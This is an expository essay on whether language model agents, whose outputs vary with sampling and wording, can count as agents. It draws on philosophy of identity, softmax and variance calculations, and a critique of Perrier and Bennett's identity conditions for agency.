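# Whether a system whose attributes and behaviour vary can still be an agent

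## What agency is and why a language model agent's outputs vary

Agency is the capacity to be an agent, a system that observers can tell apart from its surroundings and that acts on those surroundings in pursuit of goals. People are the standard example, and writers have long argued over whether animals and organisations are agents too. A newer candidate is the language model agent, which is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) inside a larger program that lets it plan, use tools and act over several steps. Companies use such agents to write code and deal with customers.

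A language model agent may act differently when it receives the same request twice or when someone rewords the request. In other words, its attributes vary. An attribute is any property used to describe a system, such as a trait, a preference, a role or a way of answering.

### Agency and its degrees

In a very broad sense, agency is almost everywhere, because things act on each other whenever they affect each other. Most philosophers use the word much more narrowly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry. On the "standard conception", which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, which roughly means acting for a reason. If you intentionally turn on a light and unintentionally alert a burglar, alerting the burglar is still something you did, because it resulted from something you did intentionally.

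Another theory, the "standard theory", holds that an action is intentional when beliefs, desires and intentions cause the behaviour in the right way. Critics find this too demanding as an account of all agency, because some simple organisms seem to act without any inner representation of their goals. One reply is that the theory describes only one important kind of agency and leaves room for more basic kinds.

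Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree, rather than drawing a single line between agents and non-agents. The capacities are representing the environment and oneself, having goals, attaching expected values to the available behaviours, choosing among them, planning, learning from differences between expected and actual outcomes, and doing all of this without outside control. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it swims toward light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to settle, and Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that it is an agent to some degree. A grain of sand in the same current might follow the same path without being an agent at all. They also allow that an organised group can be an agent in its own right as well as a collection of agents.

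Language model agents rate higher on some parts of this scheme than on others. They form plans and sub-goals and take actions that change things, but their end goals come mostly from the people who operate them. For someone who holds the standard theory, the first question is whether they have beliefs and intentions at all.

### Two senses of "the same"

"The same" can mean being one and the same thing, which philosophers call numerical identity, or being alike, which they call qualitative identity. Qualitative identity comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* entry gives the example of a poodle and a Great Dane, which are alike in being dogs, though two poodles are more alike. Numerical identity does not come in degrees, at least on the usual view. A nurse who retrains as a lawyer changes qualitatively, since her job and habits are different, but she is numerically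 the same woman.

This seems to conflict with Leibniz's Law, the principle that if x and y are one thing, then whatever is true of x is true of y. The woman was a nurse in 2015 and is not one now. The usual solution is to include the date in the property, since it is true of her, now and always, that she was a nurse in 2015. Philosophers still dispute what it is for a thing to have a property at a time, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Identity Over Time* (2005) explains. But on the ordinary understanding, a thing changes when its properties differ over time while it remains the same thing.

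Aristotle distinguished a thing's accidental properties, which it can lose and still exist, from its essential properties, which it cannot. A house can survive being repainted but not being burned to ashes. Which properties are essential depends on the kind of thing, so we have to say what kind of thing an agent is before we can say how much change it can survive.

Identity conditions are what must hold for observers to identify something as one agent and recognise it as the same agent later. An anchor is whatever keeps an agent the same agent while its attributes change, such as a body or a legal record.

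### From a prompt to an action

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from one occasion to the next, explains how a request leads to an action. The process starts with the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to any input. They do not change while the agent works. The prompt (the request, plus instructions, earlier conversation and whatever else the surrounding program supplies) reaches the model as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the prompt and the weights to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A token with a higher score is more likely to come next.

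The scores are not yet probabilities. Some may be negative, and they need not add up to one. A formula called softmax converts them:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the outcome is.

In a simplified version of Hydari and Iqbal's example, a customer-support agent is handling a complaint about a refund and has three possible next tokens. The first begins a call to the order database and has a score of 2. The second begins a call that hands the case to a human and has a score of 1. The third begins a clarifying question to the customer and has a score of 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5, dividing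 by $T$ doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0. The exponentials become 54.60, 7.39 and 1, and the probabilities become about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

| Temperature | Look up the order | Hand to a human | Ask the customer | Chance that two runs pick the same token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

Because of rounding, the probabilities in some rows add up to slightly more than one. The last column is the sum of the squared probabilities. At temperature 1, two copies of this agent with identical weights and an identical prompt would choose different tokens at this point nearly half the time.

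The software then samples, or randomly draws, a token from these probabilities by generating a number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.67 selects the database call, one from 0.67 to 0.91 selects the human, and anything higher selects the question. A draw of 0.80 therefore sends the case to a human. At temperature 0.5, the same draw selects the database call, which now covers everything up to 0.87. At temperature zero, the software usually skips the draw and takes the top-scoring token, although deployed agents can still vary at that setting.

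According to Hydari and Iqbal, a language model's network ordinarily produces the same scores for the same prompt under controlled conditions. Randomness enters afterwards, when each token is drawn using those scores. It comes from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose output behaves like dice rolls. Anyone who restores the generator's starting state and holds the model, the prompt and the computing conditions fixed gets the same text again.

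The chosen token is then added to the prompt and the model scores candidates for the next one, repeating until the text is complete. Then the scaffold, the program around the model, takes over. It consists of the model's instructions, memory and tools, and the loop that calls the model again. If the text has the form of a tool call, the scaffold carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and starts the next round. A run is one execution of this whole process from a given starting prompt.

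Suppose that two runs of the support agent differ in that one early token. In the first, the scaffold queries the database and finds a record of a late delivery, and the model next writes about issuing a refund. In the second, the complaint goes into a queue for a human, and no record enters the prompt. From then on, the model scores tokens against a different history in each run. The token decides whether the customer gets the money today, whereas in a chatbot it might have changed only the wording of an apology. The difference can also come later in a tool call. Hydari and Iqbal describe a data agent whose database query selects "active" accounts in one run and "active" or "pending" accounts in another, so a difference of a few characters changes which people are included.

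Language model agents often act differently when given the same task more than once. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran agents built on four models, none newer than late 2025, ten times on each of 200 questions. The agents averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct action sequences per ten runs, depending on the model. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, also describe agents that start from identical states but call different tools, with differences that compound over time.

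Two runs can also call the same tools in the same order and differ only in the inputs they give those tools. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes these levels of variation and hypothesizes at the outset that the choice of tools varies much less than the inputs. "The agent behaved differently" may therefore mean that it followed a different procedure, or that it followed the same procedure with a different search term.

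Some differences between runs come from changes in the agent's environment rather than from random sampling. If a web page changes or a database gains a row between two runs, the agent receives different information, and the second run is not really a repetition of the first. We would want an agent to act differently in response to such changes, so the variation that matters here is the kind that remains when the facts and the task stay the same.

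### Separating wording from sampling

Prompt sensitivity is change in a model's output when someone rewords a request without changing its meaning. The new wording is a different string of tokens, so the model computes new scores, which change the probabilities before it samples a token. Sampling, by contrast, produces different outputs even when the wording stays the same.

A standard result in statistics, the law of total variance, separates the two. Let $Y$ be 1 if an agent approves a request and 0 if it does not, and let $W$ be the wording. Then

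$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid W)] + \operatorname{Var}(\operatorname{E}[Y \mid W])$$

The first term is the average variance among runs that share a wording, which comes from sampling. The second is the variance between the average results for each wording. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$.

Suppose the agent approves with probability 0.9 under one wording and 0.5 under another, and users choose each wording half the time. The variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 within the first wording and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 within the second. Their average, 0.17, is the variance due to sampling. The overall approval rate is 0.7, and each wording's rate differs from it by 0.2, so the variance due to wording is 0.2² = 0.04. The two add up to the total variance, 0.21, which equals 0.7 × 0.3.

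An approval rate of 70% gives a total variance of 0.21, but it doesn't show how much of that comes from sampling and how much from wording. If an agent approves with probability 0.7 under both wordings, the wording has no effect and all the variance comes from sampling. If it always approves under the first wording and approves with probability 0.4 under the second, 0.12 comes from sampling and 0.09 from wording, so its decisions depend heavily on the wording.

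Trying each wording once does little to distinguish the agent in the original example from the agent that ignores wording. The first would give different answers to the two wordings 50% of the time, and the second would do so 42% of the time by chance. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran each version of a question once in *Brittlebench*, a test of how models cope with reworded and misspelled questions. They therefore treat their figure for the effect of wording as an upper limit that may include some sampling noise.

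The remedy is to run every wording many times. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, gave 12 models 10 prompts each, all asking for uses of a plastic bottle, and collected 100 answers for every pairing. For the originality of the ideas, the prompt accounted for about 36% of the variance, the choice of model for 41% and repeated sampling for 11%, with the rest due to particular prompts suiting particular models. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for 4% and sampling for 34%. So how much wording matters depends on what is measured, even for the same models on the same task. The 36% also overstates prompt sensitivity in the strict sense, because only four of the ten prompts were minor changes such as a paraphrase or added typos. The others included instructions to adopt a creative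 persona or to avoid generic ideas, which a good assistant would follow.

Another design holds one source of variation fixed while measuring the other. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measured sampling noise with ten random draws on one fixed wording, and the effect of wording with 30 variants at temperature zero. This needs fewer runs, but it measures something slightly different. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that temperature zero hides a model's uncertainty without removing it. Suppose approval depends on a single token. An agent whose probabilities of approving are 0.9 and 0.6 under two wordings will approve under both at temperature zero, and the wording will seem to have no effect. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, the answer will change from yes to no, and the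 wording will seem to decide everything.

For agents, "wording" also has to cover more than the user's sentence. Messing counts a change of scaffold as a change of prompt because the scaffold sets the standing instructions, the tools and the loop. Two products built on the same weights can therefore behave differently before a user types anything.

People and corporations also change their attributes and act inconsistently, and we still count them as agents. Does the same apply to a language model agent, whose actions can change with the wording of a request and with random sampling?

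## The comparison with humans and corporations, and the reply to it

In *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) answer that the comparison with humans and corporations does not hold. They object to the assumption that language model agents will keep the same goals and character from one situation to the next, and they want developers to measure how far this is true. They do not object to companies using such agents.

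### Four conditions for being one agent

Perrier and Bennett acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of an agent. They argue that whichever definition we choose, we first have to be able to pick the agent out and recognise it again, and they give four identity conditions for doing so.

Identifiability requires criteria for what counts as the agent and a way to check whether something meets them. An observer must also be able to distinguish the agent's effects from everything else. For a customer-support agent, that means telling its refunds apart from those that staff or other software issue.

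Continuity means that the agent stays the same agent within a single session, however short. If the support agent promises a refund at the start of a conversation, something has to preserve that promise until the end. Continuity allows for change. Perrier and Bennett hold that a system that could never change would not be an agent, and they say that which properties have to last depends on the context.

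Persistence requires that the same agent continue across separate sessions, for example from a conversation on Monday to another on Tuesday. It also requires that small disturbances do not destroy the agent or change it radically.

Consistency can mean that a description of the agent does not contradict itself, or that the agent's actions fit its intentions and objectives. The first requirement rules out less than it seems to. An agent that approved a refund on Monday and refused the same refund on Tuesday can be described consistently if we include the dates, as can the nurse who became a lawyer. The second requirement is more substantial, but people often fail to meet it too.

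Perrier and Bennett call the four conditions "necessary preconditions of agency", which suggests that nothing can be an agent without them. Meeting the conditions does not make something an agent, however, and even a mountain meets most of them.

### Four features that put the conditions at risk

According to Perrier and Bennett, four features that a language model agent inherits from its underlying model threaten these conditions. They call these features pathologies but say the same features also make language models creative and adaptable.

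The model is stateless, meaning it keeps no record of earlier calls. Unless the scaffold puts the refund promise back into the prompt, the promise has no further effect. The model is also stochastic, so the same prompt can lead to a refund in one run and a refusal in the next. This makes it hard for observers to say which traits belong to the agent.

They use "semantic sensitivity" as a broad term for prompt sensitivity. It covers innocent rewording, jailbreaks (prompts that users write to get around a model's restrictions) and "context attrition", in which the text that defines the agent loses influence as other text accumulates.

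Finally, the model is linguistically intermediated, because everything from the operator's instructions to the customer's complaint reaches it as text in one prompt. So a sentence in a customer's email can affect the agent in the same way as a sentence that defines its job. A thermostat doesn't have this problem, because a temperature reading can't change its target.

Perrier and Bennett start with the simplest case, an agent made of a language model and one prompt, with no memory or tools. An observer has only one request and one answer to go on, and cannot tell the agent apart from the model, the user's prompt or the situation the text describes. Adding the conversation history makes the answers more coherent, but whoever selects or summarises that history then decides what the agent remembers.

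External memory has the same weakness, since the model reads it as more text. It also creates a new problem, because when two agents share a model and part of a memory, it is unclear whether they are two agents or two views of one system. Tools help because each call can leave an entry in a log, but the model samples its tool calls like the rest of its output. Perrier and Bennett conclude that scaffolding reduces the instability but does not remove it.

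### The objection and the reply, step by step

The comparison with people and corporations is an objection that Perrier and Bennett raise against themselves. It can be set out like this:

1. People and corporations vary in their attributes.
2. Nobody doubts that they are agents on that account.
3. So variation in a system's attributes is not in itself a reason to doubt that it is an agent.
4. The instability of language model agents is variation in their attributes.
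5. So this instability is not in itself a reason to doubt that they are agents.

Perrier and Bennett agree that traditional agents vary. Their reply is only four sentences long, and it relies on an earlier passage about how each kind of agent meets the identity conditions. With the unstated steps filled in, it goes as follows:

1. A system can vary in its attributes and remain an agent if something other than those attributes makes it meet the identity conditions.
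2. A human has a body and a unified mind, and persists however anyone describes her. A corporation has reliable legal practices. A classical computer program has formal code.
3. A language model agent has only text and sampled output, which are the very things that vary.
4. So the tolerance we extend to people, corporations and classical programs does not extend to language model agents.

The body, the legal practices and the code are anchors. Perrier and Bennett reply that traditional agents do not get their identity from anything like a language model. This shows that traditional agents have different anchors, but it doesn't show that language model agents have none. The reply depends on the argument about the four features for that.

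### What an anchor does for a person

An anchor might make something numerically the same over time, or it might keep the thing's behaviour consistent. A human body is good at making someone the same person over time, but it does much less to keep her behaviour consistent. She may answer the same question differently before and after lunch. A company's legal record likewise makes it the same company without keeping its prices or strategy steady.

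The reply has a problem on either reading of the identity conditions. If they require an agent to remain numerically the same thing, varied output does not show that a language model agent fails them, just as a change of mind does not show that a person has been replaced by someone else. If they require stable behaviour, bodies and legal records do not guarantee it, and people and corporations need the same leniency as the software.

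Perrier and Bennett could answer that an observer of a language model agent has little except its output to judge by. They say that we rely mainly on the outputs of a model and its scaffold to judge whether the system meets the conditions. We still know who a person is when she contradicts herself, but a customer may not know whether a chatbot is the same agent if its manner and opinions change overnight. The company that runs the chatbot can use its logs to identify which model, instructions and account produced each answer, regardless of what the answer was. So the difficulty comes at least partly from the customer's lack of access to those records.

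### Why the weights might not be an anchor

If fixed code can anchor a classical program, fixed weights might anchor a language model agent. Perrier and Bennett discuss a similar suggestion, that the weights act as a memory. They reply that it is difficult or impossible at present to locate a given memory in the network, because models may store many pieces of information in overlapping patterns, and that the information is sometimes unreliable. This is a reasonable point about memory, but it doesn't rule out the weights as an anchor. A person's brain helps to make her the same person over time, even though nobody can read most of her memories from it.

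A better argument is that too many agents share the same weights. One model can run a refund agent for a shop and a coding agent for a bank at the same time, and we cannot tell them apart by their weights. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarises the philosopher David Chalmers's related reasons for denying that the model is what we talk to. He argues that the model is an abstract function that need not run anywhere, that it does not change during a conversation, and that its behaviour varies too much across contexts for any one characterisation to fit.

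But code has the same shortcoming. Two copies of a chess program can be playing different games, distinguished by the position each has stored. So the anchor of a classical program must be its code together with its stored state. Perrier and Bennett (2026) seem to agree in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, since they identify a classical agent with its state and a language model agent with whatever the system can reconstruct from text and other records.

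A scaffold is ordinary software, so it can store state too. It can keep the agent's instructions, permissions and unfinished tasks in a database and supply them to the model at every call. The most plausible anchor for a language model agent is therefore the weights together with the scaffold and its records.

Perrier and Bennett would reply that a model can depart from the records it reads. The database may limit refunds to $100, and the model may still produce a call for a $200 refund. The scaffold can block that call with a line of code that checks the amount. It is much harder to write code that checks whether the agent treated a customer fairly, so this kind of anchor secures some of an agent's commitments better than others.

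### Whether legal practice could anchor software

A corporation has no body, and Perrier and Bennett say it persists through legal practice. If so, what anchors a system's identity can lie outside the system, and courts and registries might be able to maintain the identity of software as they do that of companies.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes such an arrangement, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, a legal entity that humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. An act would legally count as the A-corp's only if it carried a secure digital certificate. The owner would give this certificate to an AI manager, which could grant limited permissions to other AI systems. The A-corp would remain the same entity even if all the models and prompts inside it changed, much as a firm does when its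 staff change.

The certificate would provide what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, which connects each action to a responsible human. They also want thick identity, which divides AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals. A certificate can't create coherent goals, but they expect competition to produce them. An AI manager that shared control with systems with different goals would risk losing the A-corp's money and computing power, and badly organised A-corps would eventually run out of both. A-corps do not exist yet, so this prediction makes a legal anchor for software conceivable but is not evidence that one would work.

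Researchers are already testing more modest arrangements. The benchmark *Identity Is More Than Recall* (September 2026) evaluates installed agents that keep a stored identity when a new conversation begins. A controlled procedure can update the contract that defines such an agent or restore an earlier version. This is a small-scale institutional practice, because the rules for changing the agent exist outside any one conversation.

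Perrier and Bennett could respond that the law anchors a corporation only because directors, clerks and judges, who have bodies and memories, carry out the legal practice. A registry of software agents might keep track of names while the software behind each name behaved erratically. This is a good point, but it weakens the original reply. It implies that legal practice settles which corporation is acting, while the people inside do much to pursue its goals. An institution could also settle which software agent is acting, and the software would then have to pursue a goal steadily.

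### Whether agents must do the same thing in the same conditions

Perrier and Bennett write that theories of agency typically presuppose consistency under identical conditions. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards, does not. Its central concept is the policy, a rule for choosing actions. *Connecting Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the usual definitions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, and a stochastic policy assigns probabilities to the actions:

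$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in that state, and the agent draws its action $a_t$ from those probabilities. A deterministic policy is the special case in which one action has probability 1.

Random choice can help an agent reach its goal. Suppose a robot starts in the left or right room of a row of three and has to reach the middle one. Its sensors can't tell the outer rooms apart, and it has no memory. If it always moves right, it succeeds from the left room but keeps hitting the wall in the right one. Always moving left fails from the left room. If it moves left or right with equal probability, it gets there from either side in two moves on average, and within five moves about 97% of the time. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) gives a larger example,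 in which an agent that doesn't randomise between left and right can never reach the goal from some starting points.

The best probabilities for choosing between actions need not be equal. In an example from *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024), an agent receives the same observation at every step and has two actions. The first always gives a reward of −0.5. The second gives −1, 0 or 2, depending on a state that the agent cannot see. The best policy with fixed probabilities picks the first action about 39% of the time, and it does better than always choosing the same action.

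Randomness is especially useful to agents that store little. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) explains that randomised policies usually perform far better than deterministic ones, most often when the controller has few internal states compared with the ideal strategy. Researchers in this field also study agents that treat each observation as the whole state of the world. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, calls their policies "state-free" and warns that even the best can perform very poorly. These researchers still call a system an agent when it acts randomly or stores no state, though they use the word as a technical term and are not trying to settle what philosophers mean by it.

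In *Agent Identity Evals*, a follow-up from July 2025, Perrier and Bennett concede that other agents may be stochastic, but add that the "core ontology" of a language model agent is stochastic, meaning roughly that chance affects what the agent is as well as what it does. The robot's coin toss changes its position but not its goal. A language model agent, however, may sample a sentence that restates its task slightly wrongly, and the scaffold then feeds that sentence back to the model in the next prompt.

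This differs from the robot's case, but it doesn't make the whole system random. The weights and the temperature still determine a fixed set of probabilities for each prompt, which fits the definition of a stochastic policy. A scaffold can also keep the original task in every prompt, so that a bad paraphrase is never the only version the model sees. The stronger objection is that nobody has tuned the sampling to the job. Randomising gets the robot to the middle room, but a support agent gains nothing by refunding some customers and refusing others with the same complaint. This makes it worse at support, but it is still an agent.

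### Whether people have the same defects

Perrier and Bennett also consider the objection that almost every agent has these defects to some degree. A model's weights retain information much as memory does, and a prompt retrieves it much as a question helps someone remember. The model's answers are usually relevant and rarely chaotic.

They accept that weights retain information, but reply that it takes little to make a model's answers go wrong and that agents may do something different from what they planned. This is a difference of degree between language model agents and other agents, so establishing it requires measuring both. The paper reports no experiments of its own and does not compare the error rates of language model agents with those of people.

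A stronger reply draws on Perrier and Bennett's argument, earlier in the paper, that a query can change what a language model agent is. Questioning an ordinary agent leaves the state behind its answers mostly unchanged. Rewording a question may sway a person, for example, but it doesn't change her job or her values. A language model, however, may change its standards along with its answers if a user tells it that it is a strict auditor and later that it is a lenient shopkeeper.

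How much this matters depends on what we count as the agent. If it is the character in the text, the new prompt has replaced it, but if it is the whole program, the same agent has taken on a new role, like an employee moved to another department.

### The conjectured trade-off

Perrier and Bennett conjecture that a language model agent cannot become more stable without losing some of the versatility that makes it useful. They compare this trade-off to two ideas from statistics and machine learning, but offer no proof or measurements.

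One is the family of "no free lunch" theorems, which say that no learning method beats any other when we average over all possible problems. The other is the bias-variance trade-off. When a statistical model predicts a quantity $y$ from data $x$, its expected squared error has three parts:

$$\operatorname{E}\left[(y-\hat f(x))^2\right] = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Here $\hat f(x)$ is the prediction. Bias is the error from a model being too rigid to fit the true pattern, and variance is how much its predictions would change if we trained it on a different sample. A straight line drawn through curved data has high bias and low variance, while a very flexible curve has the reverse. Perrier and Bennett suggest that, by analogy, a more deterministic agent is more identifiable, continuous and consistent but less versatile.

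The analogy with the bias-variance trade-off is loose, because variance there measures differences between models trained on different data, whereas the variation between an agent's runs comes from a single trained model. Even in statistics, the trade-off can be avoided, because more training data can reduce variance without adding bias. Determinism also doesn't imply narrowness in general. An ordinary computer gives the same result every time it runs the same program on the same input, yet it can run an enormous range of programs.

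The conjecture is more convincing about prompts than about sampling. Operators can turn a language model into a tutor or a travel agent by describing the role in text, which is much of what makes it versatile. But other text may then be able to remove that role. A developer who trained a model to ignore all such descriptions would have a more stable agent that could do fewer jobs. Lowering the temperature makes the answers less varied, but the model can still take on the same roles.

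### No agent, or no normal agent

Perrier and Bennett say that the four features cast doubt on whether language model agents meet the criteria of agency, but they defend the more modest claim that these are not "normal" agents. They add that such agents might not need to be normal.

Perrier and Bennett's argument supports only the claim that nothing guarantees that a language model agent meets the identity conditions. A system could still meet them, and a well-built support agent might keep its commitments for months. Perrier and Bennett accept that how much damage the identity problems do is largely an empirical question, and that future models may overcome them. To people who say that only performance matters, they reply that the problems may have little effect in some cases but considerable effects on complex, high-stakes planning. Someone who defends the comparison with humans could agree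 with all of this and still call the system an agent.

There is also a tension between their claim that systems satisfy the criteria of agency to greater or lesser degrees and their claim that the identity conditions are necessary. A system that fails a necessary condition for agency would normally not be an agent at all.

One way to combine the two ideas is to score a system from 0 to 1 on each condition and treat the lowest score as a ceiling on its agency. A system with 0.9 on three conditions and 0.3 on persistence would be an agent to a degree of at most 0.3, and a zero on any condition would rule out agency. This fits the follow-up, where Perrier and Bennett write of "partial agency", but it fits poorly with their finding there that agents with very low identifiability scores sometimes planned well. Another way is to require only a minimum on each condition, as they do for continuity.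 A support agent that keeps to a promise throughout a conversation may well reach a low minimum, in which case the conditions would not exclude it.

The follow-up also suggests that when an agent's attributes change, its identity may lie in the classes that the old and new attributes share. A nurse who becomes a lawyer, for example, still has an occupation. This allows for human change, but it can also allow for almost any other change, since approving a refund and refusing it are both decisions about refunds. Perrier and Bennett would need a rule about which classes count to exclude the erratic support agent but not the nurse.

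They want developers to measure how well agents meet the identity conditions before, during and after deployment. Developers would have to decide what to measure, because the parts of a support agent last for different lengths of time. A run may end in minutes, the weights may stay in use for months, and the product may outlast several models.

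## Which thing is the agent: the model, the run, the persona or the whole system

Suppose a shop's support agent gets the same refund request in ten separate runs, each starting from the same state, and approves it in seven and refuses it in three. This is inconsistent only if one agent made all ten decisions. If each run is a separate agent, the different decisions are a disagreement between agents, like two human clerks disagreeing about a refund.

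*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) makes a similar point about mental states. We need a hypothesis about what "it" refers to before we ask whether "it" thinks or intends anything, since a model may have many copies and its conversations can move between computers. The hypothesis can be provisional, because evidence of thinking or intending may help us find the boundaries of whatever is thinking or intending.

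Ten runs make 45 pairs, and 21 of these (7 × 3) consist of an approval and a refusal. Which thing we count as the agent determines how many of these 21 disagreements fall within one agent and how many fall between agents, but it doesn't change the total.

| Candidate for the agent | Agents in the ten runs | Disagreements within one agent | Disagreements between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | 1 | 21 | 0 |
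| The single run | 10 | 0 | 21 |
| The persona | 1 or more | 0 to 21 | The rest |
| The whole system | 1 | 21 | 0 |

### The weights

All ten runs use the same weights, so on this view a single agent approved the request seven times and refused it three times. If a rival shop uses the same model with stricter instructions, the model's refusals there belong to this agent too.

If the agent is the model, it has hardly any character of its own. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman look for something whose behaviour we can predict by attributing a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires to it, and they conclude that the model doesn't qualify. The model has a separate approval rate for every prompt, and a long list of rates is not much like a set of goals, although the 70% rate for this exact prompt may be very steady.

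The computer that runs the model is no better a candidate. According to Beckmann and Butlin, different steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, while a single chip may handle many conversations at once. If we counted agents by hardware, several of the ten runs might belong to one agent, while another run might be split between three.

### The single run

David Chalmers chooses something close to the single run. His 2025 paper on the subject starts from people's reports that they are talking to something when they talk to language models (Congdon 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*). The Simons Foundation's abstract for a Chalmers seminar with the same title as the paper, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes this something as a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret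 its behaviour as though it had the belief, whether or not it really does.

Chalmers argues that these quasi-agents are virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. He compares them to an online shopping cart, which is still one cart even if computers around the world maintain it. Beckmann and Butlin list his five requirements for the thing we talk to. It must process our messages and produce the replies itself, last through the conversation, have coherent apparent beliefs and desires, really have the quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires it appears to have, and be a single unified system. The weights do badly on coherence, and a particular computer does badly on lasting through the conversation.

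This view has two versions, one in which the agent is a virtual instance and one in which it is a thread. A virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. A thread is a chain of virtual instances, each of which takes over the conversation from the one before. The two versions give different answers when the software changes models partway through a conversation. Suppose the support agent promises a refund and the shop's software then passes the conversation to a cheaper model, which refuses to pay. If the agent is the thread, as Chalmers holds, it has broken its promise, whereas if the agent is the virtual instance, as Beckmann and Butlin argue, a new agent has declined to honour another agent's promise. Beckmann and Butlin argue this because the new model cannot use the internal results that the old model had stored. It has to process the transcript from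 the beginning, and its own results may differ.

On either version, the ten runs belong to ten different agents. Seven approve, three refuse, and none contradicts itself. But this consistency is easy to get, because we can make any erratic system consistent by dividing it finely enough. In the extreme case, every token would come from a new agent.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch comes close to accepting that extreme. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, which is too little for anything to persist. They reply that a model also draws on stored results from every earlier token. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the calculation at the 101st token uses 64,000 links to earlier ones (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 earlier tokens). Some of these links carry information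 that works much like a belief or an intention. This is a reason to stop dividing at the conversation, because nothing similar connects one run to another unless a scaffold supplies it.

The larger problem is that an agent that lasts one run can hardly hold a long plan. Suppose a customer reports a broken lamp on Monday, and the support agent promises a refund once the lamp arrives at the warehouse. When it arrives on Friday, a new run begins. Monday's agent no longer exists, so at best Friday's agent reads a note and carries out a plan it did not make. If Friday's agent refuses the refund, the promise is broken, but neither agent broke it. A run that lasts several hours can hold a longer plan, but not one that outlasts the run.

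Congdon objects that Chalmers focuses on the mechanics of talking to a language model and leaves out phenomenology, or how things are experienced. The objection matters if we want to know whether anyone is there to have experiences, but less for deciding which agent approved a refund.

### Whether a run has settled on anything

Even a single run may not contain a definite decision before the model writes one down. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. The user asks a chatbot to think of an object and tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. Suppose the answers rule out everything except a horse, a cow and an elephant. The user gives up, and the chatbot says it was thinking of a horse. The user regenerates that reply, and this time the chatbot says it was a cow.

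Both answers fit the earlier replies, but a player who had chosen a horse at the start would say "horse" every time. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the chatbot never chose an object. It gave answers that were consistent with its earlier ones, and each answer narrowed the set of objects it could still name.

The same test works for refunds. Suppose the support agent tells a customer that it has decided on her refund and will announce the decision once she confirms her address. If we regenerate the announcement ten times and get seven approvals and three refusals, the agent had not decided. Ten matching announcements would suggest that the decision was more or less fixed in advance. So commitment comes in degrees, and we can estimate it by regenerating the reply many times.

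Shanahan and colleagues add that this shortcoming is easy to overcome. The chatbot could name the object in a note hidden from the user and base its later answers on that note. A scaffold can record a refund decision in the same way.

Some commitments also form without a written note. Beckmann and Butlin describe research in which the language model Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it". A representation of "rabbit" was active inside the model before it wrote the first word of the line, and that representation influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. So language models can settle on something in advance, although a line of verse is a much shorter project than a refund.

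Consistent answers are not enough to show that a model made a choice. The benchmark *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) includes a game of twenty questions in which the model has to pick a secret word from a fixed set and loses if any of its answers contradicts the earlier ones. A model that never picked a word could still win by keeping track of which words its answers had ruled out.

### The persona

Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable set of dispositions that we can recognise again and interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. They suggest that the agent may be a persona within one conversation or a persona that recurs across a model's conversations. On the second option, several of the ten runs could belong to one agent.

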